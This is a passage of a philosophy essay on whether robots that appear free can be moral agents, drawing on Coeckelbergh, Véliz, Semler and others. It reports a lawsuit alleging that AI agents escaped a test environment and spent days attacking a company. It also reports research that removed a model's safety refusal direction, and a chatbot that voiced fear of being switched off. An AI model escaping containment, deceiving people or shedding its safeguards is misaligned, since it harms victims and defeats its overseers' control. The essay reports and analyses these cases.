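Floridi and Sanders wanted to stop treating humans as the model for agency, but Coeckelbergh replies that "system" is itself a human concept, which people apply mostly to things they have made. This objection is weak, because people also invented thermometers, which still measure something that doesn't depend on people. His better reply is that Floridi and Sanders treat ordinary experience as an illusion that experts must correct, and so repeat the mistake of philosophers who look for hidden minds. People do experience a humanoid robot differently from an email filter, and the three criteria can't explain why. Coeckelbergh would rather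 expand the set of "others" with whom people interact socially.

Véliz objects to separating accountability from responsibility. She argues that morality consists of evaluating conduct, so calling something a moral agent already treats it as a proper target of praise or blame. A tornado also moves without human help, but nobody evaluates its conduct. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a more limited distinction between agents whose actions can be morally wrong and agents that people can hold responsible for those actions. Semler's criteria for the first kind of agent are still much stricter than Floridi and Sanders's criteria for moral agency. In January 2025, Semler argued that the AI systems of the time were neither kind of agent.

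The three criteria settle very little for the daughter. They would let her call the robot a source of harm and ask somebody to repair it or switch it off, but she could have asked for the same if a faulty stairlift had injured her mother.

### Performers that feel nothing

Véliz's "moral zombies" would give to charity, betray their friends and apologise exactly as people do, while feeling nothing. They would pass any test based on appearance, but Véliz argues that they could not be moral agents. When people consider doing something, they imagine the pain or pleasure it would cause and flinch or smile at the thought, because they know what pain and pleasure are like. A zombie has no such experience to draw on. If it is standing on your foot and you tell it that this hurts, it may step off, but Véliz doubts that it would do so because it is hurting you.

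Semler replies that people constantly make moral judgements about experiences they can't imagine. Nobody knows what pain is like for an octopus, yet people can understand why causing it is wrong. Véliz can answer that these people have at least felt some pain of their own, which a machine has not. Semler asks why having felt some pain should matter so much when it tells people so little about depression or being a refugee. Semler also admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the possibility of one remains somewhat speculative.

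Coeckelbergh's shorter reply is that the daughter can't check whether anyone feels anything inwardly, so a test that depends on it is useless to her. But Véliz doesn't ask her to check. There is no good evidence that algorithms feel anything, and Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who say they do. That seems reasonable, and it undermines the case for punishing robots in particular. Véliz writes that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for someone who values it. Coeckelbergh has little reason to object to that description, since he himself wrote of a "theatre of punishment".

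Blame depends less on feeling. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed somebody, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. It seems odd to say that such a creature isn't answerable for the harm. The care robot could do most of this too, but it has no money, so somebody else would have to pay any compensation.

### Capacities that have to be real

Someone can reject the demand for consciousness and still think appearance isn't enough. Semler, in an article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, requires four real capacities: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. To be responsive to moral reasons, the care robot would have to notice that the missed tablets mattered morally, count this as a reason to phone, and be able to act on it. It would also have to be able to decide differently if the facts were different.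 To have moral understanding, it would have to explain in its own words why silence could be wrong, and apply that explanation to a similar case, such as a patient who hides a fall.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) holds that a moral agent needs intentional states, responsiveness to moral reasons and autonomy. Gudmunsen argues that a machine could respond well to moral reasons and still not be responsible if it relied on somebody else's moral judgement. An example would be a robot that looked up every dilemma in an ethics committee's rulings.

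| Author | What a moral agent needs | Must it be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Véliz | Self-governance, responsiveness to reasons, the ability to feel pleasure and pain | Yes |
| Semler | Intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, moral understanding | No |
| Gudmunsen | Intentional states, responsiveness to moral reasons, autonomy | No |
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | No |
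| Coeckelbergh (virtual moral agency) | The appearance of freedom, moral knowledge and moral imagination | No |

Like Coeckelbergh, Gudmunsen starts from the observation that people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. Gudmunsen concludes that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, but considers the reply that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. For example, shopkeepers accept banknotes by their look and feel and are nearly always right, but a perfect forgery is still a forgery. If moral agency is like money, Coeckelbergh is right that people judge by appearances, but this doesn't support his conclusion. Gudmunsen responds by narrowing the argument to non-humans, since people may well know that other humans are conscious.

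Coeckelbergh could say that a central bank knows which notes it printed, whereas nobody can look inside a mind. That is a fair answer about consciousness, but it works less well for the capacities on Semler's list, because people can investigate those. As with List's counterfactuals, an engineer could replay the week before the stroke with a more dangerous tablet. If the robot responds sensibly across hundreds of such changes, its appearance is good evidence of a real capacity. If it keeps quiet whichever tablet is involved, its speech about the patient's rights didn't come from such a capacity, and the daughter should stop blaming it even though the speech moved her.

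Coeckelbergh can accept much of this, since he thinks some ways of judging by appearances are better than others. But an observer who runs hundreds of tests is trying to find out what the robot can do, not just how it seems.

The robot's origins raise a separate doubt. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä have argued that designed agents cannot be responsible because, like people whom somebody has manipulated, they aren't in control. In a 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen largely agreed that design rules out autonomy, but allowed for exceptions and proposed evolving artificial moral agents instead of designing them. Gudmunsen's *Designing responsible agents* (2025) uses the mainstream theories of responsibility to argue against Hakli and Mäkelä. Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, Coeckelbergh's daughter may still blame a robot that seems free, but she would be mistaken, like someone who blames a man without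 knowing he is hypnotised.

### An appearance that somebody designed

Courts sometimes have to deal with people who fake remorse. A robot's remorse raises a further problem, because somebody else may have designed it for their own benefit. The manufacturer would have good reason to make the care robot weep when the daughter complains, because she may then feel too sorry for it to phone a lawyer.

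Coeckelbergh knows that designers control how robots appear, and he expects them to give robots a human "mask", or the mask of animals that remind people of babies. He still thinks players are justified in blaming a software-controlled game character if its designers create the illusion of moral agency. He accepts that people may well live in "illusion" about who is really responsible.

This seems too lenient. A juror will trust a witness statement less after learning that the defendant's brother wrote it, although the words are the same. Observers of a robot should likewise discount any apparent guilt or freedom that its maker had a motive to add. Coeckelbergh could count such discounting as one of the better ways of judging appearances, but his theory would then have to let people ask who made the appearance and why. The objection also doesn't apply if a robot comes to seem free in ways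 its makers neither planned nor wanted, because nobody would have designed that appearance to mislead.

### Whether the makers escape

Véliz's more important worry is practical. If people wrongly treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design, commission and supervise them will be "let off the hook" and grow reckless. In the case of the stroke, the manufacturer could avoid responsibility by blaming the robot.

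This assumes that blaming the robot leaves less blame for the company, which need not be true. A nurse who makes a negligent mistake is a free moral agent, and the hospital still usually has to pay. Parents and their teenager can both be at fault for what the teenager does. A robot that appeared responsible could therefore have to answer for the stroke without anyone else being excused. Coeckelbergh's question about shared responsibility allows for this, although he also suggests that people should blame users and designers "unless and until" someone builds a robot that appears to have moral agency. The company could use that phrase to support its excuse, so he would do better to drop it.

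Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that if machines can't be responsible, nobody will be responsible for what they do. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, argues that machines don't create new problems for the practice of holding people responsible or threaten what matters about it. If so, there is less need for a virtual culprit.

Even if blame isn't a fixed quantity, people may treat it as one. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier experiments suggesting that people put more blame on machines that are more human-like. Pamela Hinds and colleagues found that people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. Taemie Kim and Hinds later found that people gave a robot more of the blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even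 when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the result.

Kawai and colleagues ran their own experiment with 48 Japanese adults in their twenties. Each played a money game ten times with a human partner, ten times with a small robot and ten times with a computer. In every round both players chose either to take more or to give way. A player who took more while the other gave way won 100 yen and the other won 20, but both lost 10 yen if both took more. The partners' choices were in fact random. The researchers also told participants, falsely, that people won 500 yen on average, so that everybody would think they had done badly. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far the partner and they themselves were responsible:

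| Partner | Partner responsible | Self responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.42 | 4.17 |
| Robot | 3.02 | 4.33 |
| Computer | 3.10 | 3.88 |

None of the differences between partners was statistically significant, so players did not shift more responsibility onto the robot than onto the computer. How people saw the robot mattered more. Those who thought it more capable of feeling held it more responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of 0.34), while those who thought it more capable of planning held it less responsible (−0.43). Kawai and colleagues suggest that when the cause of a failure is unclear, people assume that an intelligent robot played well and that they themselves played badly. In earlier studies, where the machine had plainly caused the harm, people blamed machines more when they seemed capable of planning.

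A robot that seems morally free will probably also seem to have feelings, since people link the two, so people may well blame it more than a plainer machine. The game doesn't show whether they would then blame the robot's maker less, because it included no manufacturer, the stakes were a few hundred yen, and Kawai and colleagues note that Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failures. To test Véliz's worry directly, researchers would have to give people a case like the stroke, vary how human the robot seems, and ask how much the company should pay.

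### What California does

In step 6, Coeckelbergh says that for now people should blame the users and designers, who then have to show that they were not responsible. A lawsuit from November 2026 provides a test. That July, experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents that lasted about two and a half days. The state is suing OpenAI's foundation, its business arm and up to 100 defendants it has not yet named, but not the agents themselves.

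The complaint nevertheless describes OpenAI's models as unpredictable and often deceptive in pursuing their tasks, much as one would describe wayward people. In Coeckelbergh's terms, California grants them virtual agency and assigns responsibility to the company. California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly knew that the models were dangerous, removed safeguards for testing and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The argument resembles the one against the owner of a dog that has bitten before. Evidence that the agents were known to behave badly strengthens the case against whoever failed to contain them, which is the reverse of what Véliz fears.

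Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those it alleges are risky. The state's claims are still allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson's complaint is about fairness between companies and doesn't shift any blame to the agents.

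California law also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, has been in force since January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*, some developers had tried that argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, lists the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

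The section is milder than step 6 in that it takes away only one excuse and doesn't require companies to prove that they were not at fault. They can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to the fault of another person or entity. The care robot's manufacturer could argue that the patient, who was competent, chose to stop her tablets. But the section is stricter about the future, because it makes no exception for machines that seem morally free. Even if the manufacturer proved that everyone who met the robot took it for a free moral agent, the manufacturer could not defend itself by saying that the robot had made its own decision.

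The phrase "users and designers" also leaves open which people should answer. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that when Florida sued in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, it named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. Its claims include negligence and breaches of product liability law, which treats the chatbot as a product. By November, according to Boone, at least eight states were suing over the chatbot. They allege that it pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. OpenAI says that it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. If the states are right, the company is answerable for the chatbot's convincing show of concern, among other things.

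## How soon such a robot is likely

In 2009 Coeckelbergh doubted that anyone would build a robot that seems free and imaginative, either soon or ever. Coeckelbergh expected all the artificial agents of the time to fail the test of moral appearance, and noted that some humans fail it at times too. He did not say how long a robot would have to keep up the appearance, or whom it would have to convince. His words fit at least four forecasts, and the prospects for each are different:

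- Short exchange: a system seems morally free to somebody who trades a few written messages with it.
- Long acquaintance: it still seems so after months of daily contact.
- Body: it seems so while it moves around and does things in somebody's home.
- Informed observers: it seems so to people who know that a company built and trained it.

### A few written messages

Suppose the daughter texts the care company about the missed tablet, and a language model answers without revealing what it is. It declines to mislead her, explains why, and suggests that she ask her mother. She would have no reason to think the writer had less free will than a nurse. People already rate such models' moral advice highly when they don't know its source, and they are bad at telling whether they are writing to a model or a person. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, goes further in *Seemingly Conscious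 AI is Coming* (2025), writing that AI passed the Turing test and hardly anyone noticed.

Anyone who mistakes a model for a human presumably thinks it is as free as a human, so the forecast has already failed for short exchanges with unsuspecting people. Coeckelbergh could reply that he never meant to cover such exchanges, since he accepted that people who are "deceived" about a system will treat it as a moral agent. But he counted software characters as robots and required only the appearance of freedom, so he has no obvious ground for excluding this case.

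In a well-known case from 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, was sentient, although he knew it was a machine (Fortune, 2025). He said it had described itself as a person and expressed fear of being turned off. Google put him on leave, later fired him, and called the claims "wholly unfounded." Fear of death seems to make robots in films look free, so his report hints that a chatbot could look free too. But Lemoine was arguing that LaMDA could feel, not that it could choose, and one engineer's reaction is little evidence of how other people would react.

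### Months of acquaintance

A system that talks to the same person every day has many more chances to spoil the impression. Suppose the care robot contradicts its own stated principles in one conversation in a hundred. If it has ten conversations a day with its patient, she will hear a contradiction about every ten days. People contradict themselves too, but they usually notice when somebody points it out, and they remember the correction.

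Memory was an obvious gap until recently. In August 2025 Suleyman described AI systems as close to having very long, accurate memories, and mentioned models that could take in a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 English words. If the patient and the robot exchanged 5,000 words a day, they would reach that limit in about five months, and the robot would then have to choose what to keep. If it remembered every tablet but forgot its promise not to mention nursing homes, it would not seem to have a character.

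Current assistants keep a fairly stable personality, as Shevlin observes, and agents built on language models can pursue a goal for a long time without anyone telling them what to do next. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face kept going for days, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. This is strong evidence of initiative but poor evidence of apparent moral freedom, because people were alarmed by how little the agents seemed to care about right and wrong.

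The harder requirement is that a system act consistently with the reasons it gives. If the robot argues in March that patients should control their own records, it should still act on that view in September, when a different patient's angry son demands to see his parent's records. To find out whether people would keep seeing a machine as free for that long, researchers would have to give them an assistant for six months, record what it said it would do and what it did, and ask them every month how free it seemed.

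I would expect a suitable test to favour the machines within a few years, but nobody has the evidence to be sure.

### A robot in the house

Robots have improved quickly, though from a low level. In September 2026 the California company Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a neural network that controls its humanoid robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never entered. The tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Robots using a model with the same task training but without Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%.

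The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, judged blind. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot passed the tidying task only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a human counted as failure. The robots had practised the three tasks elsewhere, so the trials tested whether they could cope with new rooms and objects but not whether they could work out a new chore.

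A 56% success rate is too low for a household. If each chore had that chance of success independently of the others, a robot would complete three in a row less than one time in five. But 凤凰网 reports that performance rose predictably as Figure added human data, so the success rate could be out of date fairly soon.

Clumsiness matters because it makes a robot's intentions hard to judge. If a robot promises to bring a patient her pill at eight and arrives without it, she may not know whether it changed its mind, forgot, or dropped the pill on the way. People can interpret a robot's actions as decisions only if it can normally do what it decides to do.

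Talking and moving may also depend on separate systems. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model trained on language and images, but 华尔街见闻 reports that Helix 2.5 learned from human behaviour alone. A robot that folds towels well may therefore be unable to discuss honesty. A manufacturer could add a language model to do the talking, but would have to make sure that the robot did what it said it would, such as making the call after saying "I'll phone her now".

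Robots at work have mostly done narrower jobs. BMW's plant in South Carolina used an earlier Figure robot for ten months in 2025, and Salvador reports that it moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW put up extra safety barriers around it. The robot had no occasion in this job to keep a promise or take anyone's side.

The company 1X is taking orders for a home humanoid called NEO at $20,000 and plans to make the first American deliveries in 2026. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands that can sense touch and control their grip, but adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. 1X lets owners schedule a remote expert to supervise difficult tasks, so behavior that appears to be NEO's own may not be. If NEO hesitated at the bathroom door and then knocked, the tact might be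 a remote employee's, much as iCub's visitors were interacting with a hidden experimenter.

But the care robot hands out tablets, keeps records and talks. It doesn't need to make beds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot that worked at a dishwasher for four minutes without human help and could pick out individual pills. A voice and a tablet dispenser on the kitchen table would need even less skill. So the need for a body pushes the forecast date back a great deal for a robot that nurses people, but hardly at all for one that mainly talks to them. Salvador also mentions a 2025 review of 41 studies of care robots, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. Those studies covered several kinds of robot, so they don't show that the new humanoids can care for anyone safely.

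### People who know how it was made

Better engineering may not be enough to make a robot appear to have free will, because people who read about robots that behave exactly like humans still see them as much less free than humans. If so, how soon such a robot is likely depends on whether people change their minds.

People may well attribute a mind to a robot even when they know a company made it. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of American adults in 2021 and 2023 for *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. People attributed significantly more mental capacities to AI in 2023 than in 2021, and one in five in 2023 believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Most of these people presumably knew that companies had made the systems.

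AI researchers seem less inclined than the public to rule out subjective experience in AI, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel from a point of view. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median estimate of the chance that AI would never have such experience was 10% among the researchers and 25% among the public.

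Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work at a human level as a therapist or a judge, but most researchers did not. A machine that did either job well would therefore put pressure on the public to see it as conscious or to give up the belief that the job requires consciousness, while most researchers could feel no such pressure.

The standard "people who know how it was made" is also vague. If one convinced person is enough, Lemoine's case nearly met it in 2022. If most of a robot's users must be convinced, as Coeckelbergh's phrase "to me and most people" suggests, there is no sign that any system has come close.

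### What the surveys forecast

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. These are the median answers:

| Date | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Other participants had to name the year by which the chance would reach a given level. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance. They could not answer "never", and this may have made the dates too early. Dreksler and colleagues say the general pattern, unlikely now but possible later, broadly matches surveys of philosophers and other experts, including Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey on digital minds.

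A 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues got a very different date. Its median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. The surveys used different terms and questions, and few members of the public probably had a settled opinion beforehand. Because the forecasts shift by two decades with the wording, they aren't much of a guide to when such AI will arrive.

The surveys asked when machines will really have feelings, but step 5 is about when they will seem to make choices, so even a reliable answer to the surveys would not predict when step 5 will happen. A robot could seem free decades before any machine felt anything. A machine with feelings could also do routine work, such as sorting invoices, that gave nobody a reason to think it had free will.

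Participants in Shepherd's experiment saw far more free will in Sal when they read that Sal was conscious. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, strong majorities of both groups agreed that AI systems with subjective experience should be accountable for their actions and should behave honestly and fairly. So if many people come to believe, rightly or not, that machines feel, many will probably begin to see them as accountable too.

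### Suleyman's forecast

Suleyman's forecast is more useful here because it concerns the appearance of consciousness. By "seemingly conscious AI" he means a system that, without being conscious, imitates consciousness so convincingly that its claim to be conscious is indistinguishable from a person's. In August 2025 he thought somebody could build one with existing technology and some that would mature within two or three years, so by August 2028 at the latest. Building it would take access to a large model, written prompts, simple tools and ordinary code, but no expensive new training.

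He listed eight ingredients: fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, a claim to have experiences, a sense of self, motivation that seems to come from within, the ability to set goals and plan, and autonomy. He thought language was already good enough and the rest were available or nearly so.

Motivation is the ingredient that matters most for step 2. Coeckelbergh suggested that a robot's mental states would not seem to have arisen freely. Suleyman imagines a designer training a system to satisfy several complicated drives, such as curiosity, and asks how a casual observer could tell these from the system's own motives. The observer probably couldn't. If the care robot asked about the patient's late husband because it had a drive to fill gaps in its knowledge, she would most likely think it was interested in him. Suleyman also expects that the fewer approvals a system needs, the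 more it will look like a real agent. This fits the finding that people see less free will in a machine that its makers can steer.

But Suleyman's forecast could come true on time without producing the robot Coeckelbergh describes, because a system could have all eight ingredients and no morals. It could be a charming companion that remembered everything, sulked when its owner went out and lied to keep her at home. The list doesn't include knowing right from wrong, keeping to a principle when that means giving something up, or finding a way out of a dilemma. Language models already do parts of this well in writing, so the missing part is again how a system acts.

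His essay also argues its case without testing it, and he calls the ideas "highly speculative". He does not say how to measure whether a system seems conscious, so people could dispute in 2028 whether he was right.

### Whether it could happen by accident

Suleyman insists that such a system will not emerge by itself, but only if somebody deliberately combines the capabilities that make it seem conscious. IBM's AI ethicist Francesca Rossi disagrees in an article from the company. She points out that developers may add natural language, memory and empathy separately, because each is useful, and then find that together they make the system seem conscious.

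Rossi's view seems more plausible, especially for apparent freedom. A manufacturer would want the care robot to remember what the patient prefers, adapt when plans fail and explain its decisions. It would also want the robot to refuse a visitor who tries to talk it into handing over the sleeping pills. Together, these features would make the robot look freer, even though the manufacturer would include them for other reasons. Suleyman admits that the capabilities on his list are what make assistants valuable, so his advice to maximise usefulness while minimising the signs of consciousness may be hard to follow.

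He also calls the arrival of these systems "inevitable", even though he urges people not to build them, because he expects that almost anyone with a laptop will be able to make one by describing it in plain English. If so, an agreement among the large companies could keep such systems out of their products but would not stop other people from building them. That makes the word "ever" in step 5 of the forecast doubtful, since it requires everyone able to build the robot to choose not to, indefinitely.

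### Training a machine to deny or affirm a mind

Developers already influence how free their systems seem by training them to describe themselves in certain ways. Many chatbots deny having feelings or consciousness because their developers trained them to. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) changed this self-description in three small open models and measured what else changed.

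The researchers changed the models' internal activity, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Safety training creates a direction in that space that separates answering a request from refusing it as harmful. When the researchers removed this direction, the models' average rating of their own mind rose from 2.17 to 4.77 out of 10. In the original models, they also found a direction along which a model agrees more strongly that it is conscious. Adding this direction to the original models raised the rating to 7.04. The average ratings for agency were 2.78 in the original models, 5.80 after the removal and 7.21 after the addition.

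The models' answers to questions from a long-running American social survey also changed. One question, about how much control people feel they have over their lives, is close to a question about freedom. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average answer was 0.10 for the original models, 0.46 for those pushed towards claiming consciousness, and 0.54 for humans. Stated belief in God and in life after death also rose. The models' ability to work out what other people think did not change significantly.

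So a company can make a model describe itself as a conscious agent without making it noticeably worse at understanding people. The company would have to be careful, because removing the safety direction also makes a model help with harmful requests, such as taking over somebody's computer. The models that claimed more mind for themselves also attributed almost as much to technology in general (6.82), and a care robot that did this would not be very convincing.

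Kim and colleagues measured the models' answers, not how people perceived the models, and larger models may respond differently. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat a chatbot's modest answers about its inner life as evidence of what engineers can't do. If the patient asks the care robot whether it could have acted otherwise, its answer may depend mostly on the manufacturer's legal concerns.

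Suleyman wants companies to go beyond such denials and build in moments that break the illusion and remind users of a system's limits, perhaps as a legal requirement. A robot that did this every morning might never seem free to its patient, however capable it was. If every manufacturer built in such reminders, they could make Coeckelbergh's forecast come true, though he did not give them as a reason.

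### Whether anyone should build it

One argument for building robots that appear to have free will and moral imagination is the worry about "psychopathic" rule-followers in Coeckelbergh's *Moral appearances* (2010). The care robot shows a more ordinary benefit. A patient who wants to keep a secret from her daughter needs somebody who will argue with her, think of something better and refuse to lie, and on many evenings only the robot is there.

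Suleyman makes the case against, mainly because he worries that many people will believe in the illusion so strongly that they campaign for AI rights and citizenship. He thinks this would disconnect people from reality and distract them from protecting humans and animals. He also mentions reports of users who fall in love with a system or come to think it is God. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins question whether there is a good reason to give machines moral reasoning. They warn that society would then have to decide what counts as an artificial moral agent, whether it deserves citizenship and whether it is responsible for its actions. Formosa and Ryan published a rebuttal, and Sison and Redín (2021) weigh both arguments using Aristotle's ethics in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*.

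Public opinion leans against building machines that feel. In a 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 69% of American respondents supported a ban on sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues asked a different question and found less opposition. In their survey, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. Neither survey covered machines that only seem to feel or choose. People might find those less troubling because nobody gets hurt, or more troubling because they are a kind of fraud.

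Most of the benefit to the patient comes from the robot's abilities, such as foreseeing trouble, inventing options and keeping its word. A manufacturer could keep these and leave out the robot's claims about itself, such as that it suffers or is afraid of being switched off, which create most of the danger. The robot would still appear free, because good judgement alone gives that appearance, but a company would lose its easiest way to exploit the patient.

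### Others who thought it out of reach

Coeckelbergh was not alone in his doubts. Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, gives a more exact argument, which starts from a mousetrap. Nobody praises or blames a mousetrap, because the people who designed and set it supplied all the rules it follows. Hew generalises this into a test:

1. Take a system S and ask what supplied its rules. Call the supplier S′.
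2. Ask what supplied the rules of S′, and call that S″. Carry on in the same way.
3. If every such chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, S is not a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for what it does.

A machine that learns still depends on rules written by humans. It may change its own rules for behaviour, but the program that makes the changes stays as a programmer wrote it. To escape this dependence, a system would have to rewrite the part of itself that supplies its rules, so that tracing their source led in a loop and never to a human. Hew considered this beyond foreseeable technology but did not call it impossible. Hew thought neural networks might offer a way, but not if humans determined their connections by training them.

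Today's language models are neural networks that companies train, so by this test they still have no responsibility. Some training methods come slightly closer to a loop. In constitutional AI, for example, a model's judgements of its own answers help shape its later rules. But humans wrote the principles and the training program, so Hew's chain still ends with them.

The test gives strange results for two identical robots if engineers designed one and the other came together by an extremely unlikely accident in a scrapyard. The chain for the designed robot ends in a human and the chain for the other does not, so only the designed one is certain to fail, even though both would think, argue and act in the same way. Hew also needs ordinary adults to pass the test, although they got many of their rules from parents and teachers, and so proposes that an adult in her right mind is among the suppliers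 of her own rules. That is reasonable, but it raises the questions of what she does to qualify as a supplier and whether a machine could do it too.

We can't infer from this how a robot will appear. The daughter could find the robot free and thoughtful even if every link in the chain of suppliers led back to the manufacturer, because she can't see the chain. Hew recognises the difference between how a robot appears and what it is, and notes that Coeckelbergh avoided the question of whether machines really deserve praise.

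The same applies to a later argument in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024), which claims that machines that infer their moral principles from examples cannot reason morally as humans do, because of the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. But no human carer has a method that settles every possible moral problem, so the robot will look no less moral for lacking one. Its task is to deal with one missed tablet before the daughter rings.

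In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, published the same year as Hew's paper, DeBaets (2014) asked instead what a machine would need to become a moral agent. The answer was a body, the ability to learn and adapt, empathy in action, and an orientation towards the good. DeBaets meant real moral agency, but people can observe much of this list, such as whether a robot has a body, learns from its mistakes and helps someone who is upset. They would need longer to judge whether it is really aiming at the good.
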